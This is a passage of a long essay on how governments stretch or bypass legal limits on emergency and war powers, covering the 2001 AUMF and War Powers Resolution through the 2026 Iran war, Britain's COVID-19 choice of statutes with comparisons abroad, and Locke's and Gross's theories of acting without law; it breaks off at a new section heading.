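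The argument for including these groups comes from ordinary war, in which a country that joins the enemy's side becomes part of the war. In 1942, for example, American troops fought Vichy French forces in North Africa, although Congress had never declared war on France. It would be absurd if a president could attack al-Qaeda but not a militia fighting Americans alongside it.

That argument is persuasive for a militia on the same battlefield, but less so for a group in another country. In the year that Americans fought Vichy France, Congress declared war separately on Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, which were already Germany's allies. Countries also usually join wars openly, whereas officials judge a militia's loyalties from intelligence the public cannot see.

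In December 2011, Congress passed a defence law that each side could cite. One section affirmed that the military could detain members of associated forces, but also stated that it did not limit or expand the president's authority under the 2001 law.

### Yemen and Somalia

Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, based in Yemen, formed in 2009 when al-Qaeda's Saudi and Yemeni branches merged. A former secretary of Osama bin Laden led it, and that December it tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. The strongest argument against applying the 2001 authorization to the group is that the law covers those behind the September 11 attacks, and an organization formed eight years later could not have been one of them unless it was really the old one under a new name. Legislators who voted for the law would probably have wanted the president to be able to attack the group, but he had time to ask Congress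 for a new vote because the campaign in Yemen went on for years.

The case for including al-Shabaab is weaker. The group emerged in Somalia around 2006, fought mainly for control of the country, and formally joined al-Qaeda in 2012. At first the Obama administration treated only individual members with al-Qaeda ties as covered by the 2001 law, but in late 2016 it decided that the whole group was an associated force. By then al-Shabaab had attacked African Union troops and the Americans advising them, which satisfied the second part of Johnson's definition. But the advisers were in Somalia partly because of the campaign against al-Shabaab. If a group can be brought under the law for attacking forces sent to fight it, a president can widen the law by sending troops.

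### The Islamic State

The hardest case came in August 2014, when President Obama began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. His administration at first reported the strikes to Congress as separate incidents under the War Powers Resolution. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* describes nearly weekly reports during August and September, after which the administration changed its argument and said the 2001 law already covered the campaign.

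Stephen Preston, Johnson's successor, explained the theory in 2015. The Islamic State had begun as al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which pledged loyalty to bin Laden in 2004 and had fought American troops ever since. Preston argued that the president had lawfully been fighting the group for a decade, and that the authorization still covered it after it quarrelled with al-Qaeda's leaders and changed its name.

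Al-Qaeda had publicly expelled the Islamic State in February 2014, and the two were fighting each other in Syria. An associated force has to fight alongside al-Qaeda, so Preston's theory needs a further rule that a group once covered stays covered, whatever it later does to al-Qaeda. That rule makes some sense, because otherwise an enemy could escape the authorization by splitting in two. But it also lets an authorization cover each fragment of an organization for as long as the fragments keep fighting Americans.

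Obama said in May 2013 that he wanted to refine and ultimately repeal the 2001 law and would not sign laws to expand it. In February 2015 he sent Congress a draft authorization against the Islamic State that would have expired after three years. Congress never voted on it, and the campaign continued under the 2001 law.

Stephanie Savell, of the Costs of War project at Brown University, counted 22 countries for which the executive branch had cited the 2001 law by 2021. The total includes countries where the United States held prisoners or supported local troops, not just countries it bombed. If consent covers only the cases legislators had in mind, most of these operations went beyond it. If the law's purpose is defined broadly enough, it would cover nearly all of them, but that purpose would have to be close to the one Congress removed from the first draft.

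### Which authorizations remain

Two other authorizations, passed in 1991 and 2002 for wars against Saddam Hussein's Iraq, also remained in force after they had served their purpose. In January 2020 the Trump administration cited the 2002 law as one basis for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Congress repealed both authorizations in a defence law that Trump signed in December 2025, almost 35 years after passing the first.

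Congress left the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) in place. On the law's 25th anniversary, the lawyer Dixon (2026) argued in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations had stretched it "beyond any reasonable interpretation". The law professor Goldsmith (2026), writing for the same anniversary in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, judged it "not terribly important today". Both could be right. Some of President Trump's recent strikes rest on the 2001 law, but his largest operations, including the war with Iran, have had no authorization from Congress. The War Powers Resolution should have constrained those operations.

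### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. If a president sends forces into hostilities without authorization, the resolution requires a report to Congress within 48 hours. The fighting must stop within 60 days of the report, or up to 90 if the troops need longer to withdraw safely, unless Congress authorizes it. The deadline takes effect without any action by Congress, so it works like a sunset clause on the president's decision.

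As Just Security points out, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, accepted in 1980 that Congress may set a 60-day limit on military action it has not authorized. Presidents have therefore had good reason to argue that the limit did not apply to them instead of challenging it. Grimmett (2001) wrote in *The War Powers Resolution*, a Congressional Research Service report, that every president since 1973 had considered the law's central features unconstitutional, which is too sweeping if those features include the 60-day limit.

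They could do so because Congress never defined "hostilities" in the statute. A House committee had said it chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired a shot. But the committee put this explanation in its report on the bill rather than in the statute itself, and in 1975 the State Department offered a narrower definition, under which hostilities meant American units actively exchanging fire with an enemy.

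### Libya and the boat strikes

In March 2011 the United States joined a NATO bombing campaign in Libya. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out, Obama continued without a vote in Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel thought the operation still amounted to hostilities, but Obama disagreed. His administration argued that the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the risk of escalation was low, and the United States was using limited means, such as drone strikes.

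Each of these describes a real feature of the campaign, which involved no American ground troops. Together they create a peculiar rule, under which a country with good enough aircraft can bomb a weaker one for months without being in hostilities, because the weaker side can't shoot back. The people being bombed would not describe it that way. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also disagreed, and approved language stating that the operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities.

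The second Trump administration took this reasoning further. In September 2025 it began bombing boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, saying that they carried drugs. When the Resolution's time limit expired in November, an unnamed official told the *Washington Post* that the operation did not count as hostilities because the crews were too far away to endanger Americans. Yet the administration had reported the first strike to Congress under the Resolution, and Just Security notes that none of the other grounds for such a report fitted, so the administration had apparently treated the same kind of strike as hostilities in September.

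Other presidents have kept the word but counted the fighting as a series of separate events. During the "tanker war" of 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration treated each clash with Iran in the Persian Gulf as its own event and reported it separately, so that no single event lasted 60 days. The Biden administration did much the same with strikes on Iranian-backed militias in late 2023 and early 2024. A lawyer writing in Just Security calls this "salami-slicing".

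### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Congress had not authorized the war. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit was due to expire on May 1.

A ceasefire began on April 7. On April 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that, in the administration's understanding, the clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire, as OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026) reports. The next day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026).

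The letter said the two sides had not exchanged fire since April 7. But the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 a destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which Marines then seized. *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, told the Office of Legal Counsel that the blockade was itself a form of hostilities. The Supreme Court took a similar view in the 1860s, when it treated Lincoln's blockade of the South as proof of a state of war. Within a week of the first letter, American forces had destroyed six Iranian speedboats and bombed the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official said the bombing did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

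The argument would have been weak even if the ceasefire had held completely. Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that nothing in the Resolution lets the clock pause. The first phase of the war lasted 38 days, and if a lull after that long resets the count, a president can fight for most of every two months indefinitely.

Large-scale strikes resumed on July 7. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) describes a formal notice to Congress that opened a new 60-day period. The watchdog group POGO contrasted this with a State Department memo from April, which had described the conflict with Iran as "ongoing" since at least June 2025. The administration had thus treated about eight months of relative calm before February as part of one continuing conflict, which helped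 justify the attack under international law. It then treated three months of blockade and intermittent fire as a gap between two wars, which helped it restart the 60-day clock.

The second period, counted from the July 10 notice, ended on September 8, but the fighting continued. The war had cost more than $38 billion by August 1, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate reported in the Associated Press's *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026).

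Congress objected this time. The House voted 215 to 208 on June 3 for a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw, and the Senate agreed to it later that month. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) calls this the first time both chambers had used the War Powers Resolution's provision for concurrent resolutions. Trump did not comply. Since the 1983 immigration case that also weakened the National Emergencies Act, most lawyers have thought that a concurrent resolution cannot bind a president. Republican senators reversed their position the day after their vote, after Trump had berated them at a private lunch. The House passed another resolution in September, 220 to 204, but the Senate rejected it 48 to 51 on November 19, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

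### Why the limits gave way

Both laws were worded loosely enough for officials to stretch them. The 2001 law depends on what the president "determines", and the Resolution depends on the word "hostilities", which Congress explained outside the text. Better definitions would have helped with the boat strikes, but less with the Islamic State, because that dispute was about whether two organizations were really one, which a legislature could hardly have settled in advance.

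The 2001 law's lack of an end date caused a separate problem. When Obama asked Congress for a new authorization in 2015 and got no answer, he could continue military operations under the 2001 law. A three-year limit would have forced a vote in 2004, when Congress could have decided openly what to do about associated forces.

Secrecy kept the public from knowing what it might object to. In 2013 the Defense Department refused to publish its full list of associated forces, saying it could harm national security. In 2010 the Justice Department wrote a legal opinion on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen. A drone killed him in 2011, but the department released the opinion only in 2014, after a court ordered it to. Obama did not publish a broad account of his legal theories until December 2016, weeks before leaving office. The government can legitimately hide its sources and its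 next target, but it has a much weaker reason to hide how it reads a public statute. According to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, the Trump administration had still not published its precise interpretation of the Resolution in late May 2026.

Many legislators preferred not to know, or at least not to vote. Members who approve a war share the blame if it goes badly, and those who oppose it can look weak if it goes well. In 2017 a House committee approved Barbara Lee's proposal to repeal the 2001 law, but Republican leaders removed it before the full House could vote. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on May 20, 2026, House leaders postponed a vote on Iran, apparently because they expected to lose it.

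Judges have rarely filled the gaps Congress left in war authorizations. In 2016 Nathan Smith, an army captain serving in the campaign against the Islamic State, asked a court whether the 2001 law covered the campaign. The judge dismissed the case, holding that Smith had suffered no injury the court could remedy and that the question belonged to the elected branches. An appeals court later declared the dispute moot because Smith had left the army. Individual members of Congress almost certainly cannot sue. Service members probably have the best chance, according to the lawyers at the Brookings meeting, but few want to sue their commander.

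These causes reinforced one another. Some judges have suggested that they might step in if Congress and the president had reached an open impasse, so when Congress avoids voting, it also keeps the courts out. Executive branch lawyers can then cite the silence of both as evidence that neither objected.

### Whether paying for a war is consenting to it

The best defence of the 2001 law's extensions is that Congress's silence amounted to consent. Goldsmith, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, and Curtis Bradley have argued that Congress knew how presidents were using the law and accepted it, in part by paying for the operations. If so, the consent of 2001 matters less, because later Congresses gave their own.

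The evidence that Congress accepted the use of the 2001 law against the Islamic State is fairly good. Obama announced the campaign on television, and Congress then voted billions of dollars for it year after year. The government cited that funding in its response to Captain Smith's lawsuit. Legislators also knew they could refuse, since Congress had forced Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia in 1973 by cutting off the funds. And when Congress repealed the two Iraq authorizations in 2025, it almost certainly knew that the 2001 law was still in force.

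The War Powers Resolution bars anyone from inferring authority for hostilities from a spending law unless that law specifically grants the authority and refers to the Resolution. But in a 2000 opinion on the 78-day bombing of Kosovo, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a spending law can authorize a war even without meeting those conditions, if Congress clearly meant it to. It reasoned that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one must express its approval.

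This argument is sound as a point about legislative power, and it resembles Waldron's case against letting earlier majorities rule later ones. But it does not settle what the later majority meant by voting for the money. When they voted, a statute provided that funding a war did not authorize it. Many members had troops from their own districts in the field, and the money came in one enormous bill that also covered salaries and ammunition. Members could therefore vote for the bill without agreeing to the war.

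For funding to count as acquiescence, legislators must also have had a fair chance to refuse. The president can veto a funding ban, so an operation can continue with the support of just over a third of one chamber. Legislators also can't accept a legal theory that officials have not shown them. The argument that Congress approved an operation by funding it is therefore strongest for the open campaign against the Islamic State and much weaker for operations against groups whose status the government kept secret.

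Executive branch lawyers rest much of the president's power to use force without authorization on a long history of Congress letting him do it. As Anderson points out, they have cited resolutions without legal force as evidence of that acceptance when the resolutions favoured the president. By the same reasoning, the June resolution on Iran should count as evidence of refusal, and it will test whether the lawyers apply their argument when it weakens the president's case. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in his 1952 opinion on presidential power that a president's authority is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The Senate's vote in November makes Congress's current will less clear, but 51 senators declining to order a withdrawal is not the same as Congress voting for the war.

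Some reformers want to change what happens when Congress does nothing. Just Security's July article, by former government lawyers who oppose the Iran war, supports bills that would shorten the time limit on unauthorized operations to 20 days and automatically cut off their funding when it expired. The shorter limit would rarely hamper the response to a genuine emergency. Presidents have filed nearly 40 reports on hostilities that they described as rescues or responses to threats, and 30 of those operations were over within two days. With an automatic cut-off, Congress would no longer fund a war by default when it avoided voting, and officials who kept spending would be breaking a separate law on the use of public money. The bills, which a president could veto, also define "hostilities", because without a definition a president could say that the cut-off had never been triggered.

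## Why emergency laws were bypassed in the COVID-19 pandemic

American presidents used the 2001 war authorization well beyond what Congress had approved. In March 2020, by contrast, the British government decided not to use a sweeping emergency law written with epidemics in mind. A government bypasses an emergency law when it acts under another law or a new one instead. The limits that the legislature put in the emergency law then do not apply, even if officials are using very similar powers.

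### The law Britain left unused

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that take effect before Parliament has voted on them. They can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including amending other Acts, but they cannot impose military service, ban strikes or change criminal procedure. The official notes to the Act list an epidemic as an example of an emergency.

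Ministers must satisfy a "triple lock" before they can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* report (November 2025) describes the three tests as emergency, necessity and urgency. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to deal with it, and the need for them must be urgent. The necessity test includes a last-resort clause, section 21(5), which bars ministers from using the Act if existing laws would work well enough without a risk of serious delay.

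Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, or they lapse. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones and seek approval again. Parliament can amend or cancel them at any time, and if it is in recess, it must return within five days. Ministers must normally consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but do not need their consent. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) credits these safeguards partly to a joint committee of both Houses, which examined the draft bill in calm conditions.

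### What ministers used instead

Most of the rules that changed daily life in England came from the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament added the relevant powers in 2008, after the SARS outbreak. Before the pandemic, ministers had last used them in 2010, for matters such as disinfecting buildings. Regulations that restrict people's rights normally need Parliament's approval in advance, but if a minister declares the matter too urgent to wait, they take effect at once and Parliament votes later.

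The government also wrote a new law of more than 340 pages, the Coronavirus Act 2020. It let retired doctors return to work, extended sick pay and allowed courts to hold more hearings by video. It did not include a specific lockdown power for England, although Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown on March 23, the day the House of Commons began debating the bill. The government made the lockdown regulations three days later, under the 1984 Act.

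| | Civil Contingencies Act regulations | Urgent regulations under the 1984 Act | Coronavirus Act 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before taking effect | None | None | Both Houses, in three sitting days |
| Later votes | Both Houses within 7 days | Both Houses within 28 days, not counting longer recesses | Commons every six months |
| Expiry | 30 days | Whenever the minister chooses | Two years for most provisions, which ministers could change |
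| Parliament's power to amend | At any time | None | While passing the bill |

The six-monthly votes on the Coronavirus Act gave the Commons little control. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*, a Commons committee criticized them as "take it or leave it", because members could not reject one power without voting down the whole Act.

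Ministers soon treated the urgent procedure as normal. In the two years to March 2022, ministers in London made 100 sets of domestic public health regulations by the urgent procedure and only one with Parliament's prior approval, according to figures cited by the Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers (2025). Some of these regulations did not seem urgent. On May 11, 2020, the government advised people to wear face coverings, but it did not make them compulsory on public transport until June 15, which left five weeks in which Parliament could have voted.

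### The reasons ministers gave

On February 27, 2020, officials in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning unit, advised against using the 2004 Act. Their note, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released as *Covid-19 and the Civil Contingencies Act (2004)* (2025), described the epidemic as a "rising tide". The officials expected about eight weeks' notice of its peak, which was enough time to pass a bill, so a court might find that emergency regulations were not urgently needed. Judges can strike down regulations but not an Act of Parliament, and nobody knew how they would interpret the 2004 Act because no government had used it.

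Officials also had political concerns. Parliament would have to approve new regulations every 30 days and might have to return from its Easter recess. The first use of the Act would be controversial and might look like an overreaction or a failure to prepare. A briefing written for Johnson before a ministerial meeting on March 2 warned that using the Act would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip", and ministers at the meeting chose a new bill instead.

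In public, ministers mostly gave legal reasons. On March 19 Jacob Rees-Mogg, the minister in charge of government business in the Commons, told members that the government had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the Act. Yet the briefing for Johnson had recorded that Rees-Mogg would prefer to use the Act. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the Inquiry that the Act covered only unforeseen events and that the government could use it for only 30 days. In November 2020 Johnson relied on the last-resort clause, saying that the 1984 Act already supplied the powers.

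Hancock and Rees-Mogg's argument about foresight has little support in the Act. Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021), in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, point out that the Act does not require an emergency to be unforeseen, and that its first part, on planning for emergencies, would make little sense if it did. The 30-day limit was also less of an obstacle than Hancock suggested, since ministers could renew the regulations with Parliament's approval.

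The officials' argument about urgency was reasonable in February, when they expected a bill to come first. It was much weaker by March 23, when the government wanted a lockdown within days. Ministers then repeatedly declared under the 1984 Act that new rules were too urgent to wait for a vote.

Johnson's reason was the strongest legally, but it depended on the 1984 Act being adequate. Lawyers disagreed about whether Parliament had meant that Act to allow restrictions on the whole population, and the Court of Appeal did not confirm that it did until December 2020. Ministers who had avoided another law because of legal risk therefore also took a legal risk by using the 1984 Act.

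Many critics suspected that ministers wanted to avoid scrutiny. *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid* (Lent, 2020) raised the possibility in June 2020, and Moosavian and colleagues argue that ministers chose a new bill partly because they wanted less oversight. The February note partly supports the critics, because officials listed repeated votes as a drawback of using the existing emergency laws. But officials also preferred a bill because Parliament could examine it before it became law. This was a good democratic reason, though it no longer applied to the lockdown power once ministers left that power out of the bill.

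The Inquiry found that using the 2004 Act for the first few weeks would have given Parliament more time to examine the Coronavirus Bill, but it did not decide whether the Act would have been better overall. The Lords committee had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, but warned that the 2004 Act gives ministers much broader powers than the 1984 Act. The Independent Commission did not think the 2004 Act was generally suitable for health emergencies. It proposed keeping the 1984 Act but letting ministers use the urgent procedure only after declaring an urgent health situation. Parliament would have to approve the declaration beforehand or within 14 days, and the declaration and any urgent regulations would expire after two months.

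### The bill prepared in advance

Ministers thought they had time to pass a law partly because officials had already drafted much of one. After Exercise Cygnus, an October 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, the government prepared a Pandemic Influenza Emergency Bill. Officials briefed Hancock on it on February 7, 2020. Clara Swinson, a senior health official, told the Inquiry that this work played a key role in passing the Coronavirus Bill in time.

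A pre-drafted bill is not an advance authorization, because it gives officials no power until the legislature passes it. Nobody can misuse it before then, and legislators can adapt it to the disease that arrives. But the legislature must be able to meet and vote after the danger appears. That may be possible in a pandemic that gives several weeks' warning, but a pre-drafted bill would not help a mayor whose town will flood tomorrow.

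Having a draft ready helped Britain legislate quickly but added very little deliberation. The government had not consulted Parliament on the text before the pandemic. Another 41 days passed between Hancock's briefing and the bill's introduction, and Parliament then had three sitting days to consider it. The Lords committee recommended consulting Parliament on future drafts of this kind, and the Independent Commission recommended publishing them.

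If the government had published the draft in 2017, the people affected could have had an early hearing, which disability advocates did not get in Maryland's ventilator planning. Legislators could also have debated whether the bill needed a lockdown power and what limits that power should have. Publication would not have amounted to public consent, because nobody would have voted for the bill and ministers could have changed it before introducing it.

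### France, Canada and Spain

In *States of Emergencies*, Versteeg and Ginsburg (2020) distinguish governments that declared a constitutional emergency from those that relied on existing statutes or passed new ones. Britain used both existing and new statutes. France, Canada and Spain each took a different course.

France already had a state-of-emergency law, passed in 1955 during the Algerian war. It covers a "public calamity" as well as threats to public order, and the government had used it for almost two years after the Paris attacks of November 2015. But its best-known powers, such as house arrest and police searches, are better suited to finding suspects than to slowing an infection. The government instead began its first lockdown on March 17, 2020, under the public health code and a doctrine of exceptional circumstances that judges had developed. Six days later, France enacted a law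 creating a separate "state of health emergency".

The new law listed measures suited to an epidemic, such as quarantine and limits on travel, and it had an expiry date. It also let the cabinet declare a health emergency for a month without a vote in parliament, whereas a state of emergency under the 1955 law needs parliament's approval to continue beyond 12 days. Parliament itself declared the first health emergency, for two months.

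Canada's Emergencies Act lets the federal government declare a "public welfare emergency" because of disease, but only as a last resort, when the situation is beyond the provinces' capacity or authority. In March 2020 every province and territory declared an emergency under its own laws. When Prime Minister Justin Trudeau consulted the provincial premiers in April about using the federal Act, they unanimously opposed it. The federal government used its Quarantine Act to control arriving travellers and left most other restrictions to the provinces. It did not use the Emergencies Act until the protests of 2022.

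Spain used its existing emergency powers. Its constitution provides for states of alarm, exception and siege, and a 1981 law lists epidemics as grounds for declaring a state of alarm. The government declared one on March 14, 2020, and ordered people to stay at home except for listed purposes. A state of alarm lasts 15 days unless the lower house of parliament extends it, which the house did six times, until June 21.

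In July 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court ruled, by six votes to five, that the home confinement had been unconstitutional. The majority held that a state of alarm allows the government to limit freedom of movement but not to suspend it, and that the confinement amounted to a suspension. It said the government should have declared a state of exception, which requires the lower house's approval beforehand. But the constitution limits a state of exception to 60 days, and the first state of alarm had lasted 99. In October 2021 the court also rejected a later six-month extension, partly because it had left parliament without regular control over the government.

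### Who declared an emergency

Spain was one of 99 governments, about half the world's total, that had declared an emergency over COVID-19 by May 10, 2020, according to *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021). Bjørnskov and Voigt relied on news reports and required at least two independent sources for each declaration. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) reports that 43 percent of countries with emergency provisions in their constitutions had declared a state of emergency over the virus. The two figures are not directly comparable because Bjørnskov and Voigt also counted countries without such provisions.

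Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether governments were responding to the disease or to what they could gain from declaring an emergency. They scored each constitution on how hard it is to declare one, based on who may declare it, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution allows. They also scored the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. They conclude that these political costs and benefits largely explain the use of emergency powers in the first wave, as in earlier crises.

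Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that many governments issued decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency. India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive order, without involving parliament. They suggest that both governments may have avoided emergency declarations because earlier abuses had made such declarations unpopular.

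This research supports the suspicion that strict safeguards can push governments towards other powers. But the two scales measure constitutions, while the British and Canadian emergency laws are ordinary statutes. A pattern across countries also cannot show why a particular cabinet made its choice, and the British documents are better evidence for that.

### Testing the explanations

Governments bypassed emergency laws partly because the laws were poorly suited to a pandemic, especially in France, where a law associated with riots and terrorism offered few of the measures doctors wanted. The Independent Commission found that all ten foreign countries it studied had to amend or supplement their laws during the pandemic. Norway's main infection law, for example, dated from 1994, and its drafters had HIV in mind and had not planned for national limits on movement, so the law lacked safeguards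 for imposing them.

Britain's 2004 Act could have authorized a lockdown. Its main disadvantage was that regulations had to be renewed every 30 days in a crisis that would last for months. Spain's experience suggests that frequent renewal was manageable, at least at first. Its lower house voted to extend the state of alarm six times, for about two weeks each time. The government later obtained a single six-month extension, but a court ruled against it.

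**Last-resort clauses** had a more direct effect. Legislators add them so that officials will use ordinary laws when those are good enough, so leaving an emergency law unused can be what they intended. Canada's decision largely fit that intention, because the provinces had the necessary powers and were using them. In Britain, official guidance reinforced the clause. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* explains that the guidance reserved the 2004 Act for the most serious category of emergency, such as an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

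The clause caused trouble in Britain because the ordinary law had weaker safeguards than the emergency law, so a minister who followed the clause avoided the monthly renewals and Parliament's power to amend. Legislators can prevent this by attaching safeguards to the action instead of the statute. For example, if every rule confining healthy people to their homes needed a vote within seven days, ministers could not avoid the vote by using a different Act. The Lords committee similarly said that the government should have voluntarily accepted safeguards comparable to those in the 2004 Act.

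Federal politics was decisive in Canada, where the premiers' opposition would have made a declaration very difficult. It is less clear that relations with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland drove the British decision. The February note does not mention them. Mark Drakeford and Nicola Sturgeon, who led the Welsh and Scottish governments, told the Inquiry that the choice had been London's. Both later defended the choice because it let them respond to local conditions. The resulting differences between the four nations' rules help explain the later argument over the decision more than the decision itself. Johnson came to regret those differences, and Simon Hart, then the Welsh secretary, said that the choice of law was the decision he would most like to change.

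Habit is harder to separate from the other causes. British governments declared emergencies 12 times between 1921 and 1974 under an earlier law, each time over strikes. The 2004 Act replaced that law but had not been used by 2020. The longer it went unused, the more extreme a first use seemed and the less certain lawyers were about how judges would rule. Officials cited both problems in 2020. But familiarity was not enough in France, where the government knew the 1955 law well and still wanted a new one.

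### How much harm bypass did

Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries during the first months of the pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often played important roles. Many theorists had assumed that other institutions lose control of the executive in an emergency, because only the executive is quick and well informed enough to govern. Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that these older theories came from national security crises and may not fit a pandemic. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *New article by CCP co-director explores executive power in times of pandemic* quotes their conclusion that several institutions are more likely than an executive acting alone to produce a response that reflects local preferences, does not discriminate and ends on time.

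On this view, which statute a government uses matters less than whether other institutions can still check it. In Canada, for example, provincial legislatures and courts could examine the restrictions. Declaring a formal emergency would not necessarily have helped. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite earlier research finding that natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, even after accounting for the type of disaster and the number of people affected. Badly governed countries may be more likely to have such constitutions, so the powers may not have caused the deaths, but the finding gives no reason to think that declaring an emergency saves lives.

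The argument depends on the other institutions continuing to work. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, declared an emergency four days later, and then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting to confirm the emergency. Mauritius suspended its national assembly. Working courts may also find that a government broke the law, as Spain's courts did. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with stronger rule of law, perhaps because the same lockdown is more likely to break the law where the law protects more freedoms.

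Britain's courts and Parliament kept working, but Parliament's control often came too late. In Wales, ministers sometimes replaced regulations before the Welsh Parliament had debated them. The pace of change also caused mistakes in the criminal courts. All 311 cases brought under the Coronavirus Act involved a wrong charge. Courts had to overturn 53 convictions. About a fifth of the 2,607 cases under the coronavirus regulations also involved wrong charges. The government amended one set of English travel rules 57 times, and prosecutors sometimes charged people under versions that no longer applied.

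Not all of these errors can be blamed on bypassing the 2004 Act. Ministers using the Act would still have had to change the rules quickly, and making new regulations every 30 days might have added more versions. The bypass more clearly damaged public consent. Parliament had approved broad emergency powers in 2004 together with strict controls on them, but in 2020 the public lived under similar restrictions without those controls. The Court of Appeal held that the restrictions were lawful, but they were still not the arrangement Parliament had debated for such an emergency.

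In March 2026 the UK government agreed to review whether ministers could use the 2004 Act at the start of a future pandemic. In July the Cabinet Office confirmed in its *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) that no government had yet used the Act's emergency powers, and asked the public whether the triple lock was still appropriate. The Inquiry had recommended making prior approval standard under public health law, but the government did not promise to do this and said that future governments should choose the procedure case by case. Loosening the triple lock would make the 2004 Act easier to use, but ministers could still use the 1984 Act, which has weaker controls, instead.

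## What officials may do when no prior rule fits

British ministers in March 2020 had several laws to choose from, but an official may also face a danger that no law covers. Suppose a wildfire is heading for the river town at night. The flood law gives the mayor no power over fires, and the state legislature is in recess. She wants to clear the nearest streets and bulldoze an empty house to make a firebreak. She can't reach the owner, and without the firebreak the whole row will burn.

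### Acting for the public good without a law

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains nearly the same example. Locke argued that following a law strictly can do harm, for instance by stopping someone who needs to "pull down an innocent man's house to stop the fire". So he thought rulers should have what he called prerogative, the power to act for the public good where no law applies and sometimes even against the law.

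Locke wrote that legislators cannot foresee everything, and that a legislature is not always in session and has too many members to act quickly. He also thought that prerogative rests on a kind of consent. People accept a government for their own good, so they tacitly allow a ruler to help them without a legal rule authorizing it.

Consent this broad settles few disputes. If the mayor bulldozed ten houses and the owners thought nine of the demolitions pointless, Locke would ask whether she had done the town good or harm. But he admitted that there is "no judge on earth" between a ruler with this power and a legislature that meets only when the ruler calls it, as Parliament did in his day. The people can then only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means revolt, so nine householders would have no practical remedy. Locke also repeated a saying that good princes are the most dangerous to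 liberty, because worse successors treat their actions as precedents.

Locke suggested that where the law gives no direction, the ruler may act only until the legislature can "conveniently be assembled". On that view, the mayor's authority is temporary and ends sooner if the legislature can meet sooner.

### Breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) rejects Locke's blanket consent but keeps some of the flexibility Locke gave officials. He argues that an official who believes the nation is in grave danger may break the law, provided she openly admits it. The public then judges what she did, through its representatives or at an election. It may protect her from lawsuits, or remove her from office and prosecute her.

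In Gross's main example, the police hold a woman who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall, and they are certain that only torture will make her reveal where it is. Gross would not write an exception into the ban on torture, because he thinks emergency powers tend to spread into ordinary law. He expects the police to torture her anyway. He wants them to have to admit it without knowing whether the public will forgive them, because that uncertainty gives officials a reason to hesitate. Even if the public forgives them, the woman might still receive compensation.

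Thomas Jefferson came close to following this procedure in 1807. After a British warship attacked an American one while Congress was in recess, he bought munitions with money Congress had not approved, then explained himself and asked for approval. Members of both parties broadly accepted his reasoning. Public judgment can also take a long time. In New Orleans in 1815, General Andrew Jackson ignored a court order and jailed the judge who issued it. He paid a $1,000 fine himself, and Congress repaid him 29 years later.

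The weak point is the confession, because an official who expects punishment has a strong reason to hide what she did or insist that it was legal. Gross concedes that even Jefferson, who believed the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 went beyond the Constitution, said so in a private letter. The public may also forgive too easily if the people harmed are unpopular.

### Staying within the law

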